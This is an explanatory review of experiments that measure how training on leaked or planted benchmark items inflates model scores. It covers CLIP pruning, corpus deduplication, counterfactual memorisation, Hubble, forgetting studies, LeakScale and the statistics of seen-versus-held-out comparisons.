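Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch depended more on which images were in the training set than on how many there were. It fell much faster with near pruning than with random pruning, while far pruning did little harm. With half the images removed, the far-pruned model scored 50.21%, slightly above the 48.61% of the model trained on all of them. A model trained on a set of the same size, 100 million images, produced by a general method for removing redundancy, scored 41.70%.

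To test whether near pruning had simply deleted the images most useful for any task, Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored the same models on two sets of digit images, which look nothing like ImageNet. In several cases the pattern reversed, with near pruning raising accuracy and far pruning lowering it. Near pruning against ImageNet-Sketch also lowered accuracy more on drawings and other artistic renditions, while near pruning against ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered it more on photographs.

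Deleting a quarter or more of the collection removes far more than copies of test items. It also removes much of the data from which CLIP could learn about a whole style of image, so this experiment measures the value of related training data more than the effect of contamination.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues next made a narrower deletion. They added ImageNet's training images to the collection, which brought it to about 201 million images. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million images, or about 4%. They repeated the procedure for other test sets, including ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same categories) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions). The table gives accuracy in percent.

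| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet validation | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 68.66 | 43.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 68.34 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 68.71 | 45.08 |
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 49.58 | 72.74 | 68.62 | 45.08 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 68.79 | 45.33 |

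Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points, from 50.21 to 44.78. This narrower experiment had no model trained with 8.3 million images removed at random, so its baseline is the model trained on the unpruned collection. Results on other test sets partly make up for the missing control. If losing 4% of the images had weakened CLIP in general, its accuracy on photographs should also have dropped, but it fell by only 0.3 points on the validation set and rose by 0.1 on ObjectNet.

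The smallest deletions give a rough idea of the noise. Removing fewer than 400,000 images changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.3 points on ObjectNet. A drop of 5.4 points is well outside that range.

The photographs cannot show whether the model lost copies of the test drawings or lost training on drawings in general. Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch also lowered the score on ImageNet-R, a different set of images in overlapping styles, by 3.6 points, which suggests that at least part of the loss was in general training. A control that deleted 8.3 million less similar drawings could have separated the two effects, if the collection held that many.

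Mayilvahanan and colleagues were more interested in how much accuracy remained after pruning. Models trained only on ImageNet that reach 68% on the validation set would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. The pruned CLIP scored 30 points higher, so very similar training images can't explain most of its success.

The pruned collection still contained many drawings, which *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed. The researchers trained CLIP on up to 57 million natural images, with renditions such as drawings filtered out, and compared it with CLIP trained on equally large random subsets of the 200-million-image collection. CLIP trained without renditions generalised to them much worse at every size. The success that near copies could not explain therefore seems to depend heavily on having seen other drawings. For a benchmark score, that would count as ordinary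 learning from related material, not as an exposure effect.

### Removing benchmark overlap from text corpora

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* is the most thorough recent deletion experiment on language models, although it is mainly about how to choose training text. The researchers built a filter that keeps the 20% of documents whose word frequencies are closest to those of seven benchmarks. As a control, they chose the same number of documents at random, and they trained every model on 70 billion tokens. Among the models with 1.34 billion parameters trained on text from DCLM, the filtered model averaged 62.39% on the seven benchmarks and the random one averaged 58.26%.

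Leaked test items could have produced that lead, since a document that quotes a benchmark uses the benchmark's words. The researchers checked for this in two ways. One was to drop every scored item that shared 13 consecutive words with the corpus, 161 out of 36,934, and recompute the results. The lead rose from 4.13 to 4.16 points, and it changed by no more than 0.05 points in the three other combinations of model size and corpus that they tested.

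They deleted every matching document from the full DCLM training corpus, 0.13% of its 630 million documents. They then reran the selection on the remaining documents, chose the same number as before, and trained new models from scratch on the same number of tokens.

| Training text | Original accuracy (%) | After removing matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered for similar vocabulary | 62.39 | 62.17 |
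| Random selection | 58.26 | 58.77 |
| Difference | 4.13 | 3.40 |

After the cleaning, the filtered model still led by 3.40 points. Its lead shrank mostly because the random model scored half a point higher. Removing test items is unlikely to have improved the random model, and its score varied by about the same amount (a standard deviation of 0.56 points) when the researchers repeated the original training with different random seeds. Word-for-word leaks therefore explain little if any of the filter's advantage.

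The random model controls for the filter but not for the deletion, because nobody deleted a random 0.13% of the corpus for comparison. The fixed token budget makes volume an unlikely problem, though. The experiment is also a weak measure of the exposure effect on the leaked items, because they are such a small part of the test. If exposure had raised accuracy by 20 points on all 161 leaked items, accuracy over the full set of 36,934 would have risen by only 0.09 points.

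Other developers have trained language models with and without matching documents. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues flagged about 35,000 of some 155 million web documents, or 0.02%. They trained one model with 0.6 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the flagged documents, each for 100 billion tokens. The two models' scores stayed close throughout training, and neither was consistently ahead. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports mixed results. Removing matches slightly lowered the scores of its English models, but in another comparison the cleaned baseline corpus produced a better model than the original. Without several runs, or a version of the corpus with random deletions, it is hard to tell a small effect of contamination from chance.

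None of these experiments deletes equal amounts of text for exposed and unexposed groups of test items and then scores the two groups separately. Published language-model studies of that kind seem to be rare or absent, probably mainly because they are expensive. Every comparison needs at least two pre-training runs, and detecting small effects takes many more. Given the variation between seeds in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, about ten runs with the matches and ten without would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.25 points, which is barely enough to detect a half-point effect on the benchmark average.

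Scoring only the exposed items makes the effect easier to see, but there may be few of them. At 60% accuracy, a score based on 161 items has a standard error of nearly 4 points from the choice of items alone, although comparing both models on the same items removes some of that error. Planting test items takes fewer resources because researchers can choose how many items to expose and how often to repeat them. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) instead leaves the trained model unchanged and removes random test items at scoring time.

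### Counterfactual memorisation

Feldman and Zhang calculate that deleting training examples one at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs to estimate every example's effect with a standard error below 0.1. They instead trained each model on a random subset of fixed size. Each example is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same collection of models provides a comparison for every example. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller image datasets.

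Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the exposure effect on a document *x*, averaged over many models:

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

Accuracy here means how often a model correctly predicts the next token of the document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition.

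Every subset has the same size, so including *x* means leaving out some other document. The method therefore compares training on *x* with training on a random replacement, averaged over many choices of the remaining text. This averaging evens out differences in length and subject between the subsets, as well as the chance differences between training runs that make a single pair of models unreliable.

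Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three corpora (news articles, C4 and Wikipedia). For each corpus, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so a typical document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. A document's score was the average accuracy of the models trained on it in predicting its tokens, minus the average accuracy of the other models. If the models trained on a document predicted 70% of its tokens correctly and the others predicted 42%, its score would be 0.28.

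Unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages, scored highest. One press release in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of specific news events came next, with one example at 0.28, while standardised articles about stock options scored only about 0.04. Very difficult documents also had low scores, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. Training made 60 passes over the data, far more than is normal for a large language model, so ordinary pre-training would probably produce scores of a different size.

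The low scores of standardised text point to a problem with measuring contamination. If a document has nine near duplicates in the corpus, a random quarter of the corpus that excludes the document still contains at least one of them about 92% of the time. Most of the models trained without the document have therefore been trained on nearly the same text, so the difference between them and the models trained with it shrinks towards zero.

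Popular test items are copied across many web pages, so deleting or sampling those pages one by one could make a large exposure effect look negligible. Researchers need to keep or remove all copies of an item together, including any semantic duplicates they can find.

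## Randomly assigning test items to be seen or held out

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each corpus because they wanted a score for every document. When an average over many test items is enough, one training run will do. Researchers decide at random which items go into the training data, and in how many copies, and hold the others out. They train a single model and score it on all the items. The estimated effect of *k* copies is:

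effect(*k*) = accuracy on items inserted *k* times − accuracy on held-out items

The accuracies on seen and held-out items come from the same model, so the training volume, clean text, learning rate schedule and quality of the run are the same for both. Only the items differ, and researchers chose at random which ones to insert.

The groups must still be large enough for chance differences in difficulty to stay small, and the held-out items must be free of spillover.

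### How Hubble plants its test items

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open language models for research on memorisation. They planted test items in the training data, along with book passages and biographies. Most of the items come from five established benchmarks: PopQA (factual questions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The rest come from two newer tests, ELLie and MUNCH.

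Wei and colleagues first removed existing matches from the web corpus DCLM, so that an item planted once would appear only once. They searched for the texts they planned to insert and deleted 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. Most test items are so short that deleting every matching document could have removed a lot of harmless text, so they instead dropped any of these items that already appeared word for word in the corpus.

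They then randomly assigned each remaining item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (smaller datasets skipped some levels). For every item with 256 copies, there were about 2 with 64, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with 1 and 28 with none. They wanted more than 1,000 items at zero and one copy because differences there are likely to be small. A model that has seen an item 256 times nearly always gets it right, so a small group is enough to measure its accuracy.

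The researchers inserted each item between two documents in a training sequence of 2,048 tokens, which usually contains several documents. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the item. No sequence received more than one insertion. The inserted items totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, so they displaced very little clean text.

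The main experiment has eight models, a contaminated and a clean version for each combination of size (one or eight billion parameters) and training data (100 or 500 billion tokens). The formula above needs only the contaminated model, but the clean one can show whether the random assignment produced similar groups. Wei and colleagues measured how well each model's prediction error distinguished inserted items from held-out ones. The table gives the MMLU results for the largest models, as the percentage of pairs of one inserted and one held-out item in which the inserted item was more predictable. If the groups are alike, a clean model should score about 50%.

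| Copies of the inserted item | Clean model | Contaminated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 62.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
| 64 | 45.9 | 100 |
| 256 | 47.6 | 100 |

The clean model's figures are close to 50 for the larger groups and further from it for the two smallest, as expected by chance. In the contaminated model, a single copy of an item barely affects this measure, but 64 copies make every inserted item more predictable than every held-out one.

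### Accuracy at each number of copies

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy on the held-out items mostly stayed at the clean model's level, although it rose slightly on PopQA and fell on WinoGrande.

In a follow-up study, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used Hubble to test ways of correcting inflated scores. They repeatedly drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of them exposed, and compared the contaminated model's score with the clean model's score on the same items. For the eight-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, the typical error on MMLU was 1.8 points when the exposed items appeared once in the training data, 6.4 when they appeared 16 times, and 13.1 when they appeared 64 or 256 times.

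Only the exposed 30% of items could contribute to this error, so dividing the error by 0.3 gives a rough effect per exposed item. The table lists the result for each benchmark, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 8 | 39 | 80 |
| MMLU | 6 | 21 | 44 |
| HellaSwag | 3 | 17 | 19 |
| PIQA | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| WinoGrande (fill in the blank) | 4 | 10 | 15 |

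These figures are upper limits on the average gain, because the typical error (a root mean square) also includes random scatter. Scatter could account for much of the figure at one copy, but the gains at 16 copies and above are too large to be mostly scatter.

The benchmarks differ in the last column mostly because the model had more room to improve on some than on others. The clean model already answered about 80% of PIQA correctly, so an 18-point gain brings it close to a perfect score. It scored about 54% on MMLU, where the same number of copies could add 44 points. The clean models scored above 96% on MUNCH, a test of understanding metaphors, which left almost no room to improve.

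The 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token corpora contained the same planted items with the same duplication counts, but on nearly all tasks accuracy rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model trained on the larger corpus. The larger models memorised more at the same duplication count, and memorisation appeared at lower counts.

Wei and colleagues also trained six one-billion-parameter models, each with all the planted text inserted within a single half or quarter of training. By the end of training, the model with insertions only in the first quarter had not memorised the planted text, while the model with insertions only in the last quarter had memorised more than the model with insertions throughout. Across intermediate checkpoints of these models, memorisation rose while copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one, and then faded.

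### Repetition, scale and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used the same design a year earlier with smaller models. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, held out 10,000, and inserted other groups of 2,000 to 10,000 questions at random positions in the training corpus, with each question repeated 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on its group. A few benchmarks, BoolQ in particular, already overlapped heavily with the corpus. They did not remove these existing matches, so their results measure the effect of adding that many copies to whatever was already there.

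The table gives the percentage accuracy of four models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
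| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test items raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. At 144 copies, the smallest model gained more than the largest (54 points versus 43), but only because every model ended up near 96% and the largest had started higher.

In this table, bigger models also train on more text. Bordt and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the gain from seeing test items increased with model size and decreased with more training text. With training fixed at 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies rose from 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model to 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, the gain from 12 copies was 18 points after 40 tokens per parameter and no longer detectable after 300.

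They traced the second result to forgetting. In another run of the 124-million-parameter model, they inserted every copy between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, then continued training on clean text. At 60 tokens per parameter, the model still did better on every exposed group than on the held-out questions, but by 140 it had lost this advantage on all of them, even the questions with 144 copies. Fresh text seems important for forgetting, because part of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead.

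OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, showed similar forgetting. Bordt and colleagues took a checkpoint from partway through its training and inserted four copies of every question from four benchmarks into the training data, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. They held out no questions, so the original model served as the control. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and no significant gain remained on the other two benchmarks.

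The small model also forgot faster with stronger weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the published settings of larger models that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is an extrapolation, since they did not plant any items in those full training runs.

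Early copies mattered least in these experiments, as they did in the translation study but not in Magar and Schwartz's. The results for late copies differ. In Hubble, items inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than items spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found the largest effect for questions whose copies were spread as evenly as possible. They had scattered all copies at random and sorted the questions afterwards by where the copies fell, so the copies in their late group were much less concentrated than those in Hubble's.

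*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the contamination experiment as one of ten experiments inside a single training run. The main model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Bordt and Pawelczyk held out 10,000 questions and inserted others into the training data. Of these, 8,000 appeared 4 times, 5,000 appeared 12 times, 2,000 appeared 36 times, and another 2,000 appeared 144 times. Inserting a question 4 times raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and inserting it 144 times raised accuracy by 19.

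In the earlier study, a model of nearly the same size gained almost 16 points from four copies and 43 from 144 copies. The later study's model trained on more than six times as much text, which probably explains most of the difference, although the two studies also used different corpora, architectures and question formats.

### Chance differences between the groups

Random assignment can still favour one group by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model could solve exactly 500 of them without any exposure. A random split into two halves will rarely put 250 solvable items in each. A split of 258 and 242 would be ordinary, and would create an accuracy gap of 3.2 percentage points before the model had trained on any test items.

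The standard error gives the usual size of such a gap. For two groups of *n* items with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is:

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

With *n* = 500 in each group and both accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = √0.001, or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 6 points. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies this to several group sizes at 50% accuracy.

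| Items per group | Standard error (points) | Effect detectable 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 2 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and many benchmarks have only a few hundred or a few thousand. On most of them, a real effect of 2 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. This is why Bordt and colleagues pooled seven benchmarks and used at least four copies of each seen item. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, which was just within their margin of error.

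If the groups have different sizes, each fraction in the formula uses its own *n*, and the smaller group usually contributes most of the standard error. A group's contribution also depends on its accuracy. A group of 100 items has a standard error of 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy but only 1.4 at 98%, so Hubble's small groups at 256 copies are less of a weakness than their size suggests.

*Train Once, Answer All* contains a result that may come from unequal groups. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another set of questions early in training, between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, to see whether the model would forget them. At the end of training, the effect was still significant for questions with 4 copies and for those with 144, but not for the counts in between. Forgetting doesn't easily explain why the effect would last for questions with 4 copies but not for those with 36. Bordt and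 Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start.

Chance could easily produce such a pattern. The reported confidence intervals are 90% intervals, and four independent comparisons at that level would give at least one false positive about a third of the time. If the comparisons share held-out questions, they are not fully independent, and unusually hard held-out questions would make every exposed group look better. Even in the main experiment, the difference in accuracy between 8,000 questions and 10,000, at about 55% accuracy, has a standard error of 0.75 points, so the 1-point gain from four copies is weak evidence by itself.

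Bordt and Pawelczyk have a clean model that started from the same random weights and trained on the same batches, but without the experiments. If the clean model also does better on the four-copy questions than on the held-out ones, those questions were easier to begin with.

Larger groups do not remove every kind of uncertainty. Researchers often calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, resampling the items many times and recomputing the result. As Opoku and Banahene point out about their own intervals, this does not account for any influence of the trained items on the untrained ones. It also does not account for variation between training runs unless the researchers repeat the training with different random seeds. A run that is better or worse at everything raises or lowers both groups' scores together, but runs may also differ in how many of the exposed items they memorise, which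 would change the gap between the groups.

### Balancing the groups by difficulty

Researchers can reduce chance differences between the groups without adding items by stratifying. They sort the items into bins of similar difficulty, then randomly assign half of each bin to each group, so neither group can end up with most of the hard items. A clean model, or an older one that never saw the test, can supply the difficulty ratings.

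This helps more when the bins predict the model's answers better. If the model would solve 80% of the easy bin and 20% of the hard bin, the variance within each bin is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the unsorted items. With 500 items per group, the standard error then falls from 3.2 to 2.5 points. If the model would solve 95% and 5% of the bins instead, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points.

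Bordt and colleagues gave every group the same mix of the seven benchmarks, with about 22% of the questions from MMLU, 20% from PIQA and so on. This prevents one group from getting more than its share of a difficult benchmark, but questions within each benchmark also vary widely in difficulty, and how those are divided is left to chance. The equal mix lowers the standard error by only about 6%, based on the benchmark scores that Bordt and Pawelczyk list for their clean model, which range from 28% on MMLU to 74% on ARC-Easy. Sorting individual questions by difficulty could lower it considerably more.

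Stratifying also shows where the exposure effect occurs. In the follow-up to Hubble, Wei and colleagues sorted heavily repeated MMLU items by the clean model's confidence in the right answer. When 30% of a test set was exposed, the typical error in the overall score was 0.5 points if the exposed items were easy, 10.3 if they were medium, and 29.2 if they were hard. The maximum possible error was 30 points, which would require the model to go from all wrong to all right on the exposed items.

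Contamination could not improve accuracy on the easy items, because the clean model already answered them correctly. HellaSwag and PIQA also had by far the largest errors on hard items, but PopQA did not follow this order. An average over randomly chosen items can therefore poorly predict the effect of a real leak, which may contain mostly easy items or mostly hard ones.

### Near-identical items in different groups

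Larger groups and careful balancing do not help if the held-out items are not really unseen. ELLie tests whether a model can work out the words that a sentence leaves out, as in "Anna ordered tea, and Ben did too". Many of its items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. These items passed Hubble's duplicate check because their full texts differed, and random assignment then scattered them across the groups. One item might have appeared 16 times in the training data while another with the same first sentence was held out.

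The clean models scored close to zero on ELLie, but the contaminated models scored above 50% even on items with zero copies. Using those items as the control would therefore hide more than 50 points of the exposure effect. Wei and colleagues found the shared sentences when they investigated, and consider ELLie unusable for studying how corpus size affects memorisation.

Other benchmarks have the same problem as ELLie. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used. PIQA, for instance, has two separate questions about how to close a cabinet, with almost the same answer. Some pairs span two benchmarks. For example, a question in ARC-Easy and one in MMLU both have the answer that waves transfer energy. The researchers compared the correct answer texts of all the questions and removed one of each pair that was too similar. They filtered aggressively to be safe, removing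 7,386 of 16,113 PIQA questions and 29,756 of 33,410 from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations.

To check that the filter had worked, they then compared two models on 10,000 held-out questions. A heavily contaminated model, which scored over 97% on the questions it had seen, got 42.2%, and a clean model got 41.9%. The gap is well within the margin of error, so any remaining spillover was probably no more than a point or so. This check requires one additional clean model, and it would have revealed the fault in ELLie.

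Deleting near-duplicates makes a benchmark smaller. Researchers can instead keep them and assign whole families of related items to the same group, so that no held-out item has a relative in the training data. The drawback is that related items tend to be right or wrong together and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With families of *m* items whose results have a correlation of *r*, a group of *n* items is worth only about

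*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent items. For 500 items in families of five with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 167, and the standard error at 50% accuracy rises from 3.2 to 5.5 points.

A family can also contain items with opposite answers. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues used only one sentence from each pair, and their contaminated models did worse on the sentences they had left out than on unrelated unseen ones. Using the left-out sentences as the held-out group would make the exposure effect look too large.

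Training on one benchmark can also raise scores on a related one. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a partly trained model on text that included the answers to one benchmark at a time. The answers made up about 1% of the text. Training on ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, by 6.2 points. ARC-Challenge would therefore be a poor held-out control for a leak of ARC-Easy.

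## Comparing the same item in a model that saw it and one that did not

When researchers compare 500 seen items with 500 held-out ones, the standard error is about 3 points, because the two groups contain different questions. They can avoid this source of error by scoring every item in two models, one that trained on it and one that did not. A hard item is hard for both models, so subtracting one result from the other removes the item's difficulty. Hubble includes pairs of contaminated and clean models, so researchers can make this comparison for every planted item.

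Suppose researchers plant all 1,000 items of a benchmark in one model's training data. That model solves 540 items and its clean partner solves 500. Both solve the same 480, so 60 items are right only in the contaminated model and 20 only in the clean one. The estimated exposure effect is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 points, and its standard error is:

SE = √[ ((60 + 20)/1,000 − 0.04²) / 1,000 ] ≈ 0.9 points

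Two separate groups of 1,000 items with the same accuracies would give a standard error of 2.2 points, too large to reliably distinguish a 4-point effect from chance.

The improvement depends on how much the two models agree. If *A* and *B* are their results on an item, then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

and the covariance is positive when both models find the same items easy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that this is likely even for unrelated models, and recommends paired differences wherever they are practicable.

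Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. At 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because models usually sample their answers, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For two models that continued training from the same checkpoint, Wang found that this sampling noise was about six times as large as the noise from the choice of questions. Many pairs of contaminated and clean models also start from a shared checkpoint, so drawing more answers per item may help more than adding items.

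### What the two models must have in common

Pairing removes differences between items but not between models, so any gain from longer training still biases the estimate. Both models therefore need the same training volume, starting weights, batch size and learning rate schedule. They should also train on each shared document at the same point in training, because a model that saw most of its mathematics text near the end might do better on mathematics for that reason alone.

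The order of the training data matters even when nobody arranges it by subject. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times with different starting weights, five times with different data orders, and five times with both changed. The standard deviation of the final prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed, nearly as large as the 0.0082 when both changed.

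Matching the data order and the starting weights does not eliminate this noise. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice, changing only a single weight between runs, by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes over the data, the two versions differed by 10 points in accuracy. Both finished close to 90%, but over many repetitions this change caused about as much variation as new starting weights or a new data order.

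Planting test items changes training far more than altering one weight does, so a contaminated model and its clean partner will differ partly by chance, not only because one saw the items. The chance difference can be small in the overall score but large on individual items. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points between runs, yet any two classifiers disagreed on about 11% of the test images. Wei and colleagues also found that the contaminated and clean models in Hubble sometimes give different answers to items that neither trained on.

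Separating the two models later in training may reduce the noise. Summers and Dinneen also kept training identical at first and then let the runs diverge. Runs that diverged after 50 of the 500 passes varied nearly as much as runs that differed from the start, and the variation shrank gradually as the divergence came later. Two short continuations from one checkpoint should therefore differ less by chance than two full training runs, although this evidence comes from a small image model.

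### LeakScale's two halves

Singh built LeakScale from tasks that a model can only guess at unless it has seen the answer. It has 2,048 task families, each containing the original version of a task and two reworded versions. Half the families use SQL, a language for querying databases, and half use Python.

Each task concerns a short program with one missing value. For example, the program might keep only the records whose value is at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. The model sees these four options and a meaningless key, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. In the SQL tasks, the options are also meaningless codes, which stand for the real values. A private list sets which option is correct for the key, and the answer can't be worked out from the task or the background training data. Software inserts the model's choice into the program and scores it against results on hidden data. Singh kept only families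 in which the right option passed every hidden test and each wrong one failed at least a quarter of them.

For each language, Singh split the 1,024 families into two halves of 512, A and B, balanced by type of program and by the position of the correct option. The experiment used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and language, Singh trained adapter A on the answers to half A and adapter B on the answers to half B. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a model while its original weights stay fixed.

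The two adapters in a pair trained on the same number of examples, between about 170,000 and 394,000 depending on the model and language. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats, for a total of 512 × 2 × 32 = 32,768 examples per adapter. Both adapters also trained on the same unrelated instructions and on practice examples without keys. The learning rate, batch size, random seed and number of passes (one) were the same too.

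The exposure effect is then an average over families:

effect = average of (accuracy of the adapter that saw the family's answer − accuracy of the other adapter)

A general advantage of one adapter cancels out, as in the crossed deletion of corpus matches. Each accuracy comes from 16 attempts at the task, with the options in four different orders.

| Model and language | Unexposed (%) | Exposed (%) | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
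|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | +3.22 | 2.78 to 3.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | +7.20 | 5.71 to 8.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | +10.66 | 9.85 to 11.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | +4.26 | 2.97 to 5.56 |

Accuracy on unexposed tasks stayed within 0.4 points of chance, so training on one half did not help with the other. This also makes it very unlikely that a lucky training run produced the effect, because general ability does not help a model guess a random list of answers. The effect remained positive when Singh reworded the tasks.

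The intervals understate the uncertainty in the effect sizes because they cover variation between families but not between training seeds. Singh trained each adapter only once, with one seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only an adapter's training seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error on a benchmark of 1,000 items. A second set of LeakScale adapters might give noticeably different effects.

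The effects are also small for facts that appeared 64 times in training. If an adapter either recalls an answer or guesses at random, each recalled answer adds 0.75 correct answers on average, so effects of 3.22 to 10.66 points correspond to recalling about 4% to 14% of the answers. One likely reason is that Singh reduced the strength of the adapters at test time, using scaling factors between 0.28 and 0.44. Another is the sampling temperature (how randomly a model picks its output), which was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Because the strength and temperature settings varied, we can't tell from the table whether the model or the language caused the differences between its rows.

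LeakScale also differs from a typical leak. Its models start at chance on every task, so exposure can raise their scores by up to 75 points. On a real benchmark, a model can already solve many items, and exposure adds nothing to those. A model may also learn a method from a leaked mathematics problem, whereas it learns only the answer from a leaked key. LeakScale repeats every answer 32 times in each of two formats, which few real leaks are likely to do. The exposure happened during fine-tuning and no training followed it, so the results do not show how much of a pre-training leak would remain at the end of training. Singh also notes that the 512 families in a half share one adapter and may interfere with one another. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training on a whole half, which may differ from the effect of leaking a single task.

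### Subtracting the clean model's gap

Shihab and colleagues used both a clean model and held-out items in their experiment on Pythia-160M. They planted 200 SQuAD items, each of which appeared four times during 400 steps of continued training, and held out another 200. They trained five matched pairs of contaminated and clean models, each pair with its own random seed.

Their outcome is the model's error in predicting the text of an item, so a lower value means better recall. In each model, the gap is the average error on held-out items minus the average error on exposed items. The estimate is:

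contrast = gap in the contaminated model − gap in the clean model

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. An example with invented prediction errors shows how it works.

| Model | Exposed items | Held-out items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| Clean | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.20 |

The clean model saw neither group, so its gap of 0.20 means the exposed items were easier to predict from the start. Subtracting it from the other model's gap of 0.60 leaves 0.40. Shihab and colleagues divide this difference by the standard deviation of the clean model's errors. If that standard deviation were 0.50, the contrast would be 0.8.

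Comparing the models within each column gives the same answer. The contaminated model's error was 0.50 lower on the exposed items and 0.10 lower on the held-out ones, a difference of 0.40. The 0.10 could be a chance difference between the two runs, which ought to be subtracted. It could also be spillover, if practice on some SQuAD items helped with the rest. In that case, the full benefit on the exposed items is 0.50, and 0.40 understates it.

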